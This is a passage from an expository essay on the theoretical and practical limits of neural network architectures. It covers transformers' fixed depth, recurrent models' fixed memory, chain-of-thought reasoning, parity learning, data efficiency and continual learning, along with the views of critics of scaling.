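for every input x. Here σ is the function that each unit applies to its sum, the w's and b's are the units' weights and offsets, and the c's are the weights of the output. Cybenko's σ climbs from 0 to 1. Kurt Hornik showed in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks* (1991) that any continuous, bounded function will do as long as it isn't constant, so the result owes little to the exact shape of σ.

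The choice of architecture still matters even though such a plain network can approximate everything, because the theorem gives no limit on m and no way of finding the parameters. The three-letter network from the beginning has 27³ = 19,683 possible inputs, so a middle layer with one unit for each could store a separate prediction for every case. The unit for "the" would have a weight of 1 on the three matching entries and an offset of −2, so it would output 1 for "the" and 0 for anything else. To use a name forty letters back, the same method would need 27⁴⁰ units, or about 10⁵⁷. Training would fail to set most of their predictions, because almost none of those forty-letter strings occur in the training text. A more efficient network could be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't specify how small.

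The theorem also covers only functions of the inputs a network receives, so it doesn't help a network that receives only three letters. The perceptrons that correctly classified only about 58% of the relabelled ImageNet pictures are universal approximators too. The architecture claim depends on what a design can compute at a realistic size and what it learns.

### Copying from a fixed memory

A recurrent network has to answer from a memory of fixed size. If the memory holds b bits, it has 2ᵇ possible states, and two texts that leave it in the same state get the same answer. Suppose a user gives the network a text and then asks for an exact copy. With a vocabulary of 32,768 (2¹⁵) tokens, each token of a random text carries 15 bits, and 100,000 tokens carry 1.5 million. If the memory is smaller than that, some texts must share a state, and the network can't reproduce them all.

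*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a bound on every model with a fixed memory. If the memory holds b bits, the model correctly copies at most a fraction 2^b/D^L of random texts of L tokens from a vocabulary of D. A model whose memory is ten bits too small to store such texts therefore copies at most one in 1,024. The bound holds regardless of the model's parameter count or computation per token, because memory size is the only property of the model it depends on.

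A transformer is not subject to this bound because it keeps stored values for every token in its window. Jelassi and colleagues constructed a two-layer transformer that copies text by finding the earlier place where the last few tokens occurred and repeating the token that followed them. The method fails only if the same few tokens occur twice in the text. In a random text of 100,000 tokens from the vocabulary above, the chance that any run of three tokens repeats is below 0.03%. However, the memory a transformer needs grows with the text. According to Merrill and colleagues, full attention in the configuration of Olmo 3 takes between 128 and 512 megabytes per layer for 32,000 tokens, depending on the variant, compared with about 1 megabyte for a Gated DeltaNet layer.

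That 1 megabyte is 8.8 million bits, nearly six times what the random text needs. Ordinary text needs even less, because a model with Chinchilla's loss of 1.92 could in principle compress it to about 2.8 bits per token, or 280,000 bits in total. So the counting bound rarely limits modern recurrent models, which fail at copying long before they reach it.

Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 300 letters, which contain at most about 1,400 bits. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-memory model. An LSTM with 40 million parameters, the largest they managed to train, didn't learn the task at this length. When they trained models on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on longer ones, the accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM fell to zero almost at once, while that of the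 transformers fell gradually. They also gave pretrained language models a phone book and asked for one number from it. Pythia, a family of transformers, did much better than Mamba models of similar size, although Mamba had the lower loss on ordinary text. The theorem correctly predicts that transformers copy better, but in practice the fixed-memory models mostly struggle with learning to use their memory.

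### Five objects and a long series of swaps

Other tasks need hardly any memory but a long chain of steps. One example is to work out where a given ball ends up when five balls stand in a row and a text lists a series of swaps, such as the first and third, then the third and fifth. The row has only 120 possible arrangements, so seven bits are enough to remember the current one. A person can solve the puzzle by updating the row after every swap. The order of the swaps matters, so counting how often each one occurs is not enough.

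A transformer that answers in one pass can't work through the list like this. It processes all the tokens at once, layer by layer, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. A model with 32 layers gets 32 rounds of computation whether the list has ten swaps or ten thousand. It could work out the net effect of each pair of neighbouring swaps in the first round, of each group of four in the second, and so on. This takes 10 rounds for about 1,000 swaps and 20 for about a million. The number of rounds grows slowly, but a long enough list will still need more rounds than a model with a fixed number of layers has.

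Some better method may need the same number of rounds at every length. Complexity theorists study such questions with circuits, which are networks of simple logical gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a certain number of its inputs are 1. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve with a fixed number of levels, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. A transformer layer consists of sums, products and comparisons, and threshold circuits can do all of these in a fixed number of levels if the numbers have limited precision. So everything that such a transformer of fixed depth can compute in one pass lies within TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) report this result in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, citing earlier proofs, including their own.

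David Barrington proved in the 1980s that any logical formula can be translated into a series of rearrangements of five objects, such as the five balls. A method that tracked five objects in a fixed number of levels could therefore evaluate every formula. TC⁰ would then equal NC¹, a class of problems for which circuits of ordinary two-input gates need a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input length. Most complexity theorists believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. Five is the smallest number of objects for which the translation works. With four or fewer, tracking the objects breaks down into stages of counting in small cycles, which threshold circuits can do.

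Chess games, computer programs and stories can have the same structure. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, show that a fixed sequence of twelve chess moves swaps two pieces on a specially prepared board, so following a chess game can be as hard as following the balls. Running a computer program or tracking who holds which coin in a story can be equally hard, depending on how the text presents the events. The chess proof applies to a notation that gives only the starting and ending square of each move. The usual notation also names the piece, which may make the game easier to follow.

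The result rests on an unproved conjecture, and it rules out only a transformer that is right for lists of every length. It doesn't imply that a given model fails at 50 swaps. A 30-layer model that needed three layers for each round of pairing could complete ten rounds, enough for about 1,000 swaps. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of such theorems, also points out that real models have a limited context window, whereas the theory allows inputs of any length. It adds that small choices in the mathematical model, such as its numerical precision, can change the conclusion considerably.

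### Recurrence that cannot track state

A recurrent network seems well suited to this task because it can store the current row and update it at every swap. Classical recurrent networks, including the LSTM, can do this with a single layer. Merrill and colleagues proved in 2024 that, if the same conjecture holds, two of the best-known state-space models, S4 and Mamba, cannot do it for swap sequences of every length.

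S4 and Mamba both update their memory by multiplying the old contents by a matrix and adding something that depends on the new token. The matrix is always the same in S4, while in Mamba it changes with the token but only rescales each stored number separately. Many rescalings combine into a product of ordinary numbers, which doesn't depend on their order and which threshold circuits can compute in a fixed number of levels. Rescaling can't perform a swap, which has to move the contents of one memory slot into another.

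To test the theory, the researchers trained models on three tasks with 60 possible states each. The first was a version of the five-object problem, the second was addition on a clock with 60 hours, and the third was a task within TC⁰ in which order matters. For each input length, they recorded how many layers a model needed to exceed 90% accuracy. A classical recurrent network needed one layer for all three tasks at every length. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more and more layers for the five-object problem as the lists grew longer. They also needed more for the third task, which the theorem doesn't explain because that task is within TC⁰. Either these models can't express the solution for some other reason, or they can express it but training doesn't find it. Mamba and S4 never needed more layers than the transformer on the two tasks where order matters, so their recurrence brought some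 practical benefit.

A small change fixes this. If the matrix can depend on the token and isn't limited to rescaling, a single layer can track five objects, both in theory and in the experiment. Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent part of Olmo Hybrid, uses such a matrix. If two memory slots hold 3 and 7, the original version of its update can at most replace both numbers with their average, 5, which loses the difference between them. Doubling one term in the update lets the layer swap them. Merrill and colleagues adopted this change for Olmo Hybrid, while Qwen3.5 and several other large hybrids use the original version.

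They also tested small models on program-like texts. With 128 updates to five variables, a recurrent model without the doubled term named the right value 22% of the time, hardly better than guessing among five, while one with it was almost perfect. The transformer's accuracy fell quickly as the number of updates grew. When looking up one entry in a list of 128 bits, however, the transformer was nearly perfect, and the recurrent model was right only 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In a third task, the model had to follow the swaps and then use the result to look up a bit. If the same conjecture holds, neither a transformer nor a recurrent network with a fixed memory can do this at every length. A hybrid can, and the trained hybrid stayed essentially perfect at all tested lengths.

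Classical recurrent networks are more powerful on such tasks, but they are slow to train on long texts because each update has to wait for the previous one. A transformer can train on every position of a text at the same time, which allowed it to grow so large but is also part of the reason it is weak at sequential tasks. Merrill and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between expressive power and parallelism. Another widely held conjecture implies that if an architecture could solve every problem in P (the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by some power of the input length) in a single pass, nobody could spread its training on long texts efficiently over many processors. Gated DeltaNet shows that a model can have more expressive power than a transformer and still train in parallel, because its updates can be combined in pairs, much like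 the swaps. *M²RNN* (2026), motivated by the limits of transformers on state tracking, goes further and proposes a non-linear recurrent network for large-scale language modelling.

### What written steps add

All these limits on transformers assume that the model answers without writing out intermediate steps. If it writes down the row of balls after each swap, each new row depends only on the previous row and one swap, which a fixed number of layers can compute. Researchers call this intermediate text a chain of thought or scratchpad. Each written token goes back into the model as input, so the text serves as the running record that the architecture lacks.

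Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much power a given number of written steps adds. For an input of n tokens:

| Written steps | What a transformer can then solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Deciding which of two symbols is more common |
| About log n | Little or nothing more | None known |
| About n | Every task with a fixed number of possible states | Five objects and n swaps |
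| About n² | Some problems on networks of links | Whether a path connects two points |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P | Solving systems of linear equations |

In general, t written steps are enough to imitate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives a similar result for circuits, with as many written steps as gates. In its experiments on combining rearrangements, models without written steps mostly scored about 20%, the score expected from guessing among five answers.

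The proofs of what transformers can do show only that suitable parameters exist, and they assume a slightly idealised design. For example, attention has to pick out positions sharply, and the normalisation is a little more flexible than usual. Long computations also require many steps. A thousand swaps take about a thousand written rows, unless the model can reliably handle several swaps in one pass. Each new token has to attend to everything before it, so the total work of attention grows roughly with the square of the length. Merrill and Sabharwal consider the largest step counts in their theorem impractical for a large model. Errors also accumulate, so a model that gets each row right 99.99% of the time finishes 10,000 swaps correctly only about 37% of the time.

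Intermediate steps give a transformer more rounds of computation only if they contain results. Blank tokens only give it more room to compute in parallel, and theorists have shown that a transformer of fixed depth with a very large number of blanks can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. A hybrid of attention and Gated DeltaNet gains more from blank tokens. Merrill and colleagues proved that, with enough of them, it can solve every problem in NC¹, including the evaluation of any logical formula.

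Adding layers is another remedy. If the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length, a transformer can follow the pairing scheme above and can also decide whether two points in a graph are connected. Every round of pairing is the same operation, so a model could gain depth by looping one set of layers, without adding parameters. It would still need more rounds for longer inputs.

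External tools can greatly reduce the computation a model has to do. A model that can run programs needs only a few lines of code to carry out a million swaps, and if the program can read the list from a file, the number of tokens the model writes doesn't grow with the list. If the events are described in a story, the model has to extract them first. That work grows in proportion to the story's length, but each event can usually be identified from a short passage.

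Writing out intermediate steps doesn't let a recurrent network recover information about its input that its memory no longer holds. After the network reads the last token of the text, its output depends only on the state of its memory and any random choices. With b bits of memory, it can't distinguish more than 2^b texts, even if it reasons for a million steps. To get past this limit, it needs to read the text again, for example through a tool that reopens the file, or it needs some attention layers.

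### Parity: easy to represent, hard to learn

Even when suitable parameters exist, training may fail to find them. The clearest example is *parity*, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. An ordinary network needs only one middle unit per bit to compute parity. The first unit outputs 1 if there is at least one 1, the second if there are at least two, and so on. The output unit alternately adds and subtracts these values. For a string with three 1s, this gives 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, which means the number of 1s is odd.

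Transformers can represent parity as well. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) recounts that Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that they can't, but only for a simplified design in which each attention head looks at one position. David Chiang and Peter Cholak later built a more realistic transformer by hand that computes parity, but found that training didn't produce such a solution. Recurrent networks such as the LSTM learn the task easily and then handle longer strings correctly.

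*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains the difference by *sensitivity*, the average number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped. For a string of n bits, parity has a sensitivity of n, because flipping any bit changes the answer. The majority function, which returns whether most bits are 1, has a sensitivity of about √n. A function that returns the first bit has a sensitivity of 1.

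When attention spreads over a long string of n bits, each bit contributes only about 1/n to the average. To react to every bit, the network has to amplify tiny differences, which also magnifies small errors in the parameters. Hahn and Rofin proved that, on long enough inputs, a tiny random change to the parameters of a transformer that computes parity will typically ruin its answers. The parameter settings that work occupy a very narrow region where the loss is low, and the loss around that region is nearly flat. Training follows the slope of the loss in small steps, so it rarely finds them.

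Their experiments support this. They trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits and measured how much a small random change to the parameters affected the output. The effect grew steadily with string length for parity, but it was far smaller and hardly grew for majority and the first-bit function. Some runs learned parity on 25 bits. In those runs, the loss stayed high, then suddenly fell to zero just as the solution became sharply sensitive to its parameters.

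Writing out intermediate steps removes the difficulty. If the model writes down the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on, each step depends only on the previous result and one new bit. This keeps the sensitivity of each step low, and the researchers found solutions without the narrow hole even at about 300 bits. This benefit is separate from the one in the table, because parity is already in TC⁰ and in theory needs no written steps.

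Hahn and Rofin note that their theory describes only very long inputs, covers only transformers in which every position can use the whole input (in language models, each position can use only what came before), and concerns the shape of the loss rather than the path that training takes. The restriction to very long inputs matters because a failure there can be harmless at the lengths people use. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that a transformer with random parameters almost surely fails to compute parity once the input is long enough. The theorem also covers the function that returns the first bit, yet the same paper reports that transformers learn this function reliably at moderate lengths.

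*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes a different obstacle to learning, which is the number of input tokens a learner must consider together to get any useful hint about the answer. In the paper's test, a text lists the links of a network that forms either one ring of 2n points or two separate rings of n, and the model has to decide whether two of the points are connected. Any n − 1 links look the same in both cases, so a model that considers fewer than n at once learns nothing. A transformer with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task for n = 7 after about 51 million examples, and the training needed by models with 25 and 85 million parameters also rose steeply as n grew. For a variant of the task and an idealised form of training, the researchers proved that a transformer of any practical size fails to learn when n is large.

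Their measure doesn't explain the difficulty with parity over a whole string, because it assumes that the learner is given the total count of each token, and the count of 1s determines the parity. It does apply to parity over an unknown subset of the bits. When the two cases in the network task were not carefully balanced, a transformer quickly reached more than 80% accuracy, apparently by using clues such as how many links each point had. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to follow chains.

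Abbe and colleagues extended their proof to show that room for intermediate tokens doesn't overcome the obstacle if training rewards only the final answer. Training on suitable intermediate steps does overcome it, though not every set of steps generalizes to longer problems. In their best format, each step depends only on the current state of the calculation. With this format, models trained on parity problems of up to 30 bits could solve problems of 50 to 55 bits, and in one version of addition they generalized from 4 digits to 26.

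Architecture can also make parity easy to compute without written steps. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) shows that a state-space model can compute parity with a single stored number, which it multiplies by −1 whenever it reads a 1. The number's sign then gives the parity. Mamba can't do this because its multipliers are always positive, a design choice unrelated to the model's size.

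### The limits that bind a deployed system

A transformer that reasons step by step and can run programs can mostly get around the fixed-depth limit by using more computation. It can follow the five balls by writing enough rows or calling a short program. The limit still applies within each pass, so the model has to detect when a problem needs steps. If it reads a long story and immediately answers who holds which coin, its ability to reason step by step doesn't help.

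The limit also applies during training on text, because the model normally predicts each token in one pass. If the text gives the result of a long series of updates without the intermediate steps, a transformer of fixed depth can't always predict that result. The resulting loss would be part of the fitted floor, though such passages may be too rare to matter much.

A purely recurrent system is still limited by its memory, no matter what it writes, unless it can reread its input. A transformer has a milder form of this problem, because it can't use text outside its context window unless a tool can fetch it. Hybrid models avoid most of this problem by keeping some attention layers.

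The limits on learning are the hardest to assess. The experiments on parity and on rings of points trained small models from scratch on one task, whereas a deployed language model was trained on many worked examples of counting and calculating and can imitate their steps. This probably removes the obstacle for tasks that people already know how to break down. For other tasks, the results of Abbe and colleagues suggest that extra room for intermediate steps may not be enough, although they don't cover a model that has already learned many methods from other tasks.

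The weak reading of the architecture claim therefore holds, but the strong one doesn't. A fixed memory, a fixed number of rounds and a restriction to positive multipliers are design features that each make some computations impossible, however much training data the network gets. Intermediate steps and tools get around many of these restrictions by turning a network that answers in one pass into a system that can store and reuse its own results.

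## Learning from little data and learning after training

The theorems in the last section concern what a network can compute, but critics of scaling more often object to how networks learn. A child learns a language from far fewer words than a large model needs, and people keep learning all their lives, whereas a language model usually stops learning when its developer releases it. These failings count against the architecture claim only if the architecture causes them. The cause could also be the training objective, the data, or the procedure that adjusts the weights.

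### A child's words and a model's tokens

Amodei conceded to Patel in February 2026 that models train on trillions of tokens, while "humans don't see trillions of words". A person hearing 150 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would take in about 53 million words a year and need 19,000 years to hear a trillion. Children hear much less. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues say in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023) that children can learn a language from under 100 million words. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens contain roughly ten thousand times as many words.

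That ratio compares learners that achieve different things. Amodei points out that a pretrained model (one that has finished the text-prediction stage) knows more than he does about samurai, baseball and low-pass filters. A count of words also leaves out what a child learns from sight, touch and its own actions. But Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later founded Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* (2025) that a fifteen-year-old knows much less than a model but knows it more deeply, and avoids mistakes that models still make.

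A fairer test gives a network about as many words as a child encounters. The BabyLM challenge, a competition that began in 2023, limits entrants to 10 or 100 million words, including transcribed speech and children's books. The best entries in the first year used a modified transformer that learned by filling in hidden words. They outscored models trained on trillions of words on the challenge's tests, which mostly covered grammar and basic comprehension. Presenting simple text before difficult text mostly didn't help. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) reports that the second year's winner combined next-word prediction with filling in gaps. Scores also rose with training compute, even though the amount of text was capped. For grammar, the gap between children and networks may be far smaller than ten thousandfold.

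### Spending more compute on the same text

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while the compute for pretraining grows fourfold. If compute can partly replace text, developers will soon want to know how much text it can replace. The researchers asked how good a model could become with only 200 million tokens and no limit on compute.

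The obvious approach is to train on the same text several times. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a finding by Muennighoff and colleagues that up to four passes are nearly as good as new text, after which the benefit fades quickly. Kim and colleagues found that with enough passes the loss on unseen text rises again, because the network starts to memorise. Making the model bigger eventually did harm too. Even with the best number of passes for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

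Increasing *weight decay* helped. This setting shrinks every weight slightly at each update, so a weight stays large only if the data keep it large. Weight decay is a form of *regularisation*, a term for measures that discourage memorising. Developers usually set it to 0.1, but the best value for the two largest models was 3.2. With that change, larger models were always better. The part of the loss that depends on model size N fell almost in proportion to 1/N, compared with about 1/N^0.34 in the Chinchilla formula.

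Kim and colleagues then trained several networks separately on the same text and averaged their outputs. Three networks of 300 million parameters beat the estimated limit for a single network of any size. One theory is that the data contain many clues to the right answer, that a single network tends to use only some of them, and that networks with different random starting points use different ones.

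| Training method | Estimated best loss on 200 million tokens | Text the usual method would need to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
| Strong weight decay, one network | 3.43 | 2.3 times as much |
| Weight decay and many networks | 3.17 | 5.2 times as much |

The lower two rows are extrapolations to infinitely large networks and, in the last row, infinitely many of them. The best models the team trained performed as if they had been trained on 2.1 and 3.8 times as much text. A single new, small network of 300 million parameters, trained on the original text plus text written by eight averaged networks, kept 83% of their advantage.

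The researchers repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens. For all three methods, the loss fell with an exponent of 0.23 or 0.24 towards nearly the same floor. Better training therefore seems to lower the coefficient, so a fivefold saving would stay fivefold with more data. The estimates come from only four dataset sizes, all tiny by commercial standards.

In a more practical test, Kim and colleagues started with an existing Llama model of 3 billion parameters and trained eight copies on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Used together, the copies averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests. With the original training settings, one copy trained on 4 billion tokens scored 30.6%, and another trained on 73 billion scored 39.2%. Smaller batches and repeated passes over the text account for about half of the ten-point gain at 4 billion tokens, and combining the copies accounts for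 the rest.

### Was it the objective?

Another line of research seemed to show that the training objective was the problem. A *diffusion language model* typically uses the same transformer as a standard model, but it learns to fill in words hidden at random positions instead of always predicting the next one. Teams led by Prabhudesai and Ni reported in 2025 that such models reach a lower loss when text is scarce. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, noticed that these comparisons had used the usual weak weight decay. They trained both kinds of model on 100 million tokens, about the size of the larger BabyLM dataset. With 257 million parameters, the losses were:

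| | Usual weight decay | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion model | 3.60 | 3.48 |

With strong weight decay, the diffusion model's lead disappears. The two models then count as roughly equal, because the loss reported for diffusion is only an upper limit on its true loss. Xu and colleagues conclude that the standard models in the earlier comparisons had mostly suffered from too little regularisation.

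Hiding words during training still helps a little. Xu and colleagues also trained a standard model to predict the next word when some of the earlier words were hidden. This helped about as much as training on 1.3 times as much text, and it helped large models more than small ones. They also found that a shortage of text hurts large models more than small ones, which the additive Chinchilla formula doesn't account for.

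In these experiments, most of the improvement came from regularisation and averaging, and a little came from the objective. Neither study compared architectures. In a comparison described earlier, Olmo Hybrid needed 35% fewer tokens than Olmo 3 to reach the same loss, a saving of about 1.5-fold. Architecture can matter far more for a single skill. Transformers learned to copy strings from about a hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-memory model needed. For text in general, the three savings (5.2, 1.3 and 1.5) multiply to about ten, though separate gains usually combine to less than their product. The ratio of Chinchilla's training text to the language a child receives is about a thousand times larger than this factor of ten.

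### Why released models stop learning

A language model's weights usually stay fixed after release. Khurram Javed, who founded Oak Lab with Sutton, explains the main technical reason in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026). Updating the whole network on a single new example damages what it has already learned, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. The three-letter network would have this problem if someone continued its training on French text alone. It uses the same weights for both languages, and training on French would not correct changes that made its English predictions worse.

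A large batch of varied examples reduces the damage, because changes that suit only one example tend to cancel out. As Javed understands it, the programming tool Cursor does this by combining data from many users into a single update to its autocomplete model. But most learners, such as a robot or a personal assistant, have only one stream of experience. A shared update also can't teach the model something that only one user wants.

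There are also practical reasons why language models don't keep learning after training. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that a language model's knowledge stays correct because people check it in the last stages of training and then freeze the weights. A model that kept changing would need continual checking. Sara Hooker, who heads Adaption Labs, says in *Making models bigger won't get us far, AI must adapt like humans* (The Indian Express, 2026) that what developers now call continual learning is mostly retraining on more data, which takes a lot of compute.

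### Learning within the context window

A model with fixed weights can still adapt to the text in its context, as GPT-3 did when it learned new tasks from a few examples. Earlier text changes the values the network computes, which affect its later predictions. Amodei compares this to human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term". He says a person would need days or weeks to read a million tokens. A new engineer might take six months to understand a company's code, while a model can read all of it into its context.

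Patel objected that programming is unusual because most of what a newcomer has to learn is in the code. His video editors spend months learning his taste and his audience's preferences. When he asks a model to choose clips from a transcript, it does a "seven-out-of-ten job", and he cannot coach it to improve over time.

Longer contexts would help, but they need a lot of memory. If the memory that full attention uses in Olmo 3 grows in proportion to the length of the text, a million tokens would take between 4 and 16 gigabytes per layer. Amodei called this an engineering problem rather than a research problem. Patel replied that context lengths had grown from about 2,000 to 128,000 tokens between GPT-3 and GPT-4 Turbo but much less since. He added that users find models less reliable with very long texts. Amodei suggested that this can happen when developers train a model on shorter texts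 than it later has to handle.

A model also loses what it learned in context when the session ends, unless other software saves it. The design of that software can greatly affect results, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Saved text can carry facts and plans into the next session, but it doesn't make the network itself more skilled.

### Losing the ability to learn

Even if forgetting were solved, a network that trained for long enough might become unable to learn anything new. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, demonstrated this problem in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (*Nature*, 2024). In one experiment, a network learned to tell two categories of pictures apart, then another two, and so on through thousands of pairs. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a network with no middle layers.

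One way this can happen involves units that pass on zero when their sum is negative, like those in the three-letter network. If training makes such a unit's sum negative for every example, slight changes to its weights no longer affect the loss, so training stops adjusting them. In the experiments, the number of these dead units grew over time, the weights grew larger, and the units' outputs became less varied.

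The team's remedy, *continual backpropagation*, regularly resets a small fraction of the least useful units to new random weights. Ordinary training sets random weights only at the start, and Sutton argues that it gradually uses up the variety they provide. Networks with these resets kept learning. Methods that keep the weights small, such as weight decay, also helped.

Sutton now wants to combine the resets with a second remedy, in which the network also learns a separate step size for each weight. Most of the steps would be tiny, so that a new example would change only the weights that need changing. He calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" and hopes to build a much better continual learner in the next couple of years. Javed doesn't think the method would work on an existing language model, because the network has to learn its step sizes from the beginning.

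Neither remedy has yet been shown to work in a large language model. The 2024 experiments used image classifiers and simulated robots, so it is also unclear how severe the problem is in language models. Language models already go through several stages of training, and the Llama model in Kim's experiment could still learn a good deal of mathematics. But a few stages are a much easier test than thousands of tasks. Both remedies mainly change how the network learns, so this evidence counts against the usual training procedure more than against any particular architecture.

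### Critics who blame the architecture

Hooker told The Indian Express that "scaling laws are broken now" and that "the transformer architecture is dead". She still sees promise in reinforcement learning and in letting models compute for longer on each answer.

Her argument supports a weaker claim. She accepts that pretraining may still bring some gains, but doubts that anyone will make their model four times larger in the next year. This is a prediction about what companies will pay for, and it could be true even if loss kept falling as the scaling laws predict. ArchSpace's fitted laws also held for larger training runs than those used to fit them, although even these were much smaller than commercial runs. Astra scored much higher than an earlier OpenAI model on ARC-AGI-3 with the same software, which shows that progress had not stopped but doesn't show what caused it.

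Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, expects a better architecture but doesn't say the current one has reached its limit. In March 2026, he bet that researchers would find a new one "as big of a gain as transformers [were] to LSTMs", though he didn't claim to have found it. The change from LSTMs to transformers brought a gain of about eightfold in the smallest models that Gundlach's team compared and perhaps 10- to 50-fold in large ones. The critic Gary Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, treats Altman's remarks as an admission that scale alone won't lead to artificial general intelligence, but the passage Marcus quotes, which has gaps, doesn't go that far.

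### Critics who blame the objective or the data

Sutton mainly objects to what language models learn from. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Patel, he said they learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen in the world. Without a goal, he said, "there's no right thing to say", so a model has nothing to check its knowledge against. Patel summarises Sutton's view as a call for a new architecture, but in the interview Sutton mostly criticises the learning algorithm and the models' lack of goals and experience.

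Patel answered that models trained with reinforcement learning do have goals, such as solving olympiad problems. Sutton replied that a mathematical system can calculate the consequences of a step, whereas an agent in the physical world has to learn them. That answer is less convincing for programming, where a model can run its code, see the errors and receive a reward when the program works. His objection is stronger for released models, whose weights no longer change in response to surprises.

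Sutton and Javed's "big world hypothesis" holds that the world is so much more complex than any mind or simulator that no dataset can prepare a system for everything it will meet, so a learner has to keep adapting to the part of the world it is in. They reject synthetic data as a substitute. Javed says human experts would have to work out what good training data looks like before anyone could train a drone to navigate by echoes, as a bat does. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that language models both confirm and contradict his "bitter lesson", because they benefited from enormous computation but depend on a finite stock of human text.

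Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found AMI Labs, also objects to the usual objective, in his case because a model that predicts every pixel of a video has to account for details that hardly matter, such as the movement of each leaf. He has said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs," according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. His alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), turns its observations into a compressed description and predicts that instead of every pixel. The aim is a *world model*, which lets an agent predict the results of its actions before it chooses one.

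Despite its name, JEPA differs from a language model mainly in its training objective and data, and the networks inside it can be transformers. A robot using one version, V-JEPA 2, followed commands to move objects it had never seen before. But planning with world models has so far been limited to fairly short, specific tasks, according to the news site Transformer, so no one has yet shown that the approach can replace language models in general.

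### Critics who blame the way networks learn

Sutskever made a broader objection when he told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He imagines two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. The other practises for 100 hours, also does well, and will probably have the better career. He thinks models resemble the first student, because developers train them on every contest problem they can find and on more that they generate. This could explain why a model can excel in a contest but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one and then bring back the first.

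Part of that explanation is that developers may choose training tasks that resemble the tests. But Sutskever thinks people also learn by some better principle. He declined to describe it, saying that people in machine learning no longer discuss all their ideas freely. He expects that training at 100 times the present scale would make a difference but would not transform everything. Sutton blames gradient descent, the standard training method, which he says "will not make you generalize well." He thinks networks generalise well only when researchers keep adjusting them until they do.

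Sutton's claim is hard to test on large models because, as he says, nobody knows exactly what they were trained on. ARC-AGI-3 reduces this problem by using unfamiliar games. Astra's results on these games make it hard to argue that current models can't work out new rules at all, but they don't show that Astra learns as efficiently as a person.

### Amodei's reply

Amodei agrees that the difference in sample efficiency is real, but doubts that it matters much. A language model starts with random weights, whereas a newborn's brain already has regions connected to particular inputs and outputs. He therefore places pretraining between evolution and a person's lifetime learning, and in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning. On this view, it is misleading to compare a model's training text only with the words a child encounters, because training also has to supply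 what the child inherits.

This reply defends scaling, but it also implies that architecture may matter. Inherited brain connections are an inductive bias, and so is a network's design. If those connections save a child a great deal of data, a better design might do the same for a network. The reply therefore fits the middle reading, on which architecture affects how much data a system needs, but it doesn't support the strong one.

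Sutskever had accepted part of the appeal to evolution a few months earlier. He said that evolution may well explain why people see and move so well, since their ancestors needed these abilities for millions of years, but that it can't easily explain why people also learn mathematics and programming well, because these are too recent. He concluded that people "might have just better machine learning, period".

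That conclusion is plausible but not certain, because new skills can build on older ones. Sutskever himself notes that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but he thinks he could already recognise cars well enough for driving when he was five. Mathematics may likewise draw on inherited abilities for language, quantity and space. The publication Transformer compares the 50 supervised hours that Florida requires of young drivers with the more than 200 million miles that Waymo's self-driving cars have covered. The 50 hours leave out the teenager's earlier years of practice at seeing. Waymo's total grows with every trip, so it doesn't measure how much driving the system needed to learn.

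Amodei and his critics also disagree about whether continual learning is necessary. He thinks that pretraining, reinforcement learning and long contexts may be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". Patel doubts that AI will change the world much unless it can learn on the job. Sutskever imagines a superintelligence as an eager fifteen-year-old who knows little at first and learns each profession by practising it. In February 2026, Amodei said there was a "good chance" that developers would solve continual learning within a year or two, perhaps partly through longer contexts, but if Javed is right, they will have to train a new model from scratch to do so.

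## Sensory substitution: seeing through touch and sound

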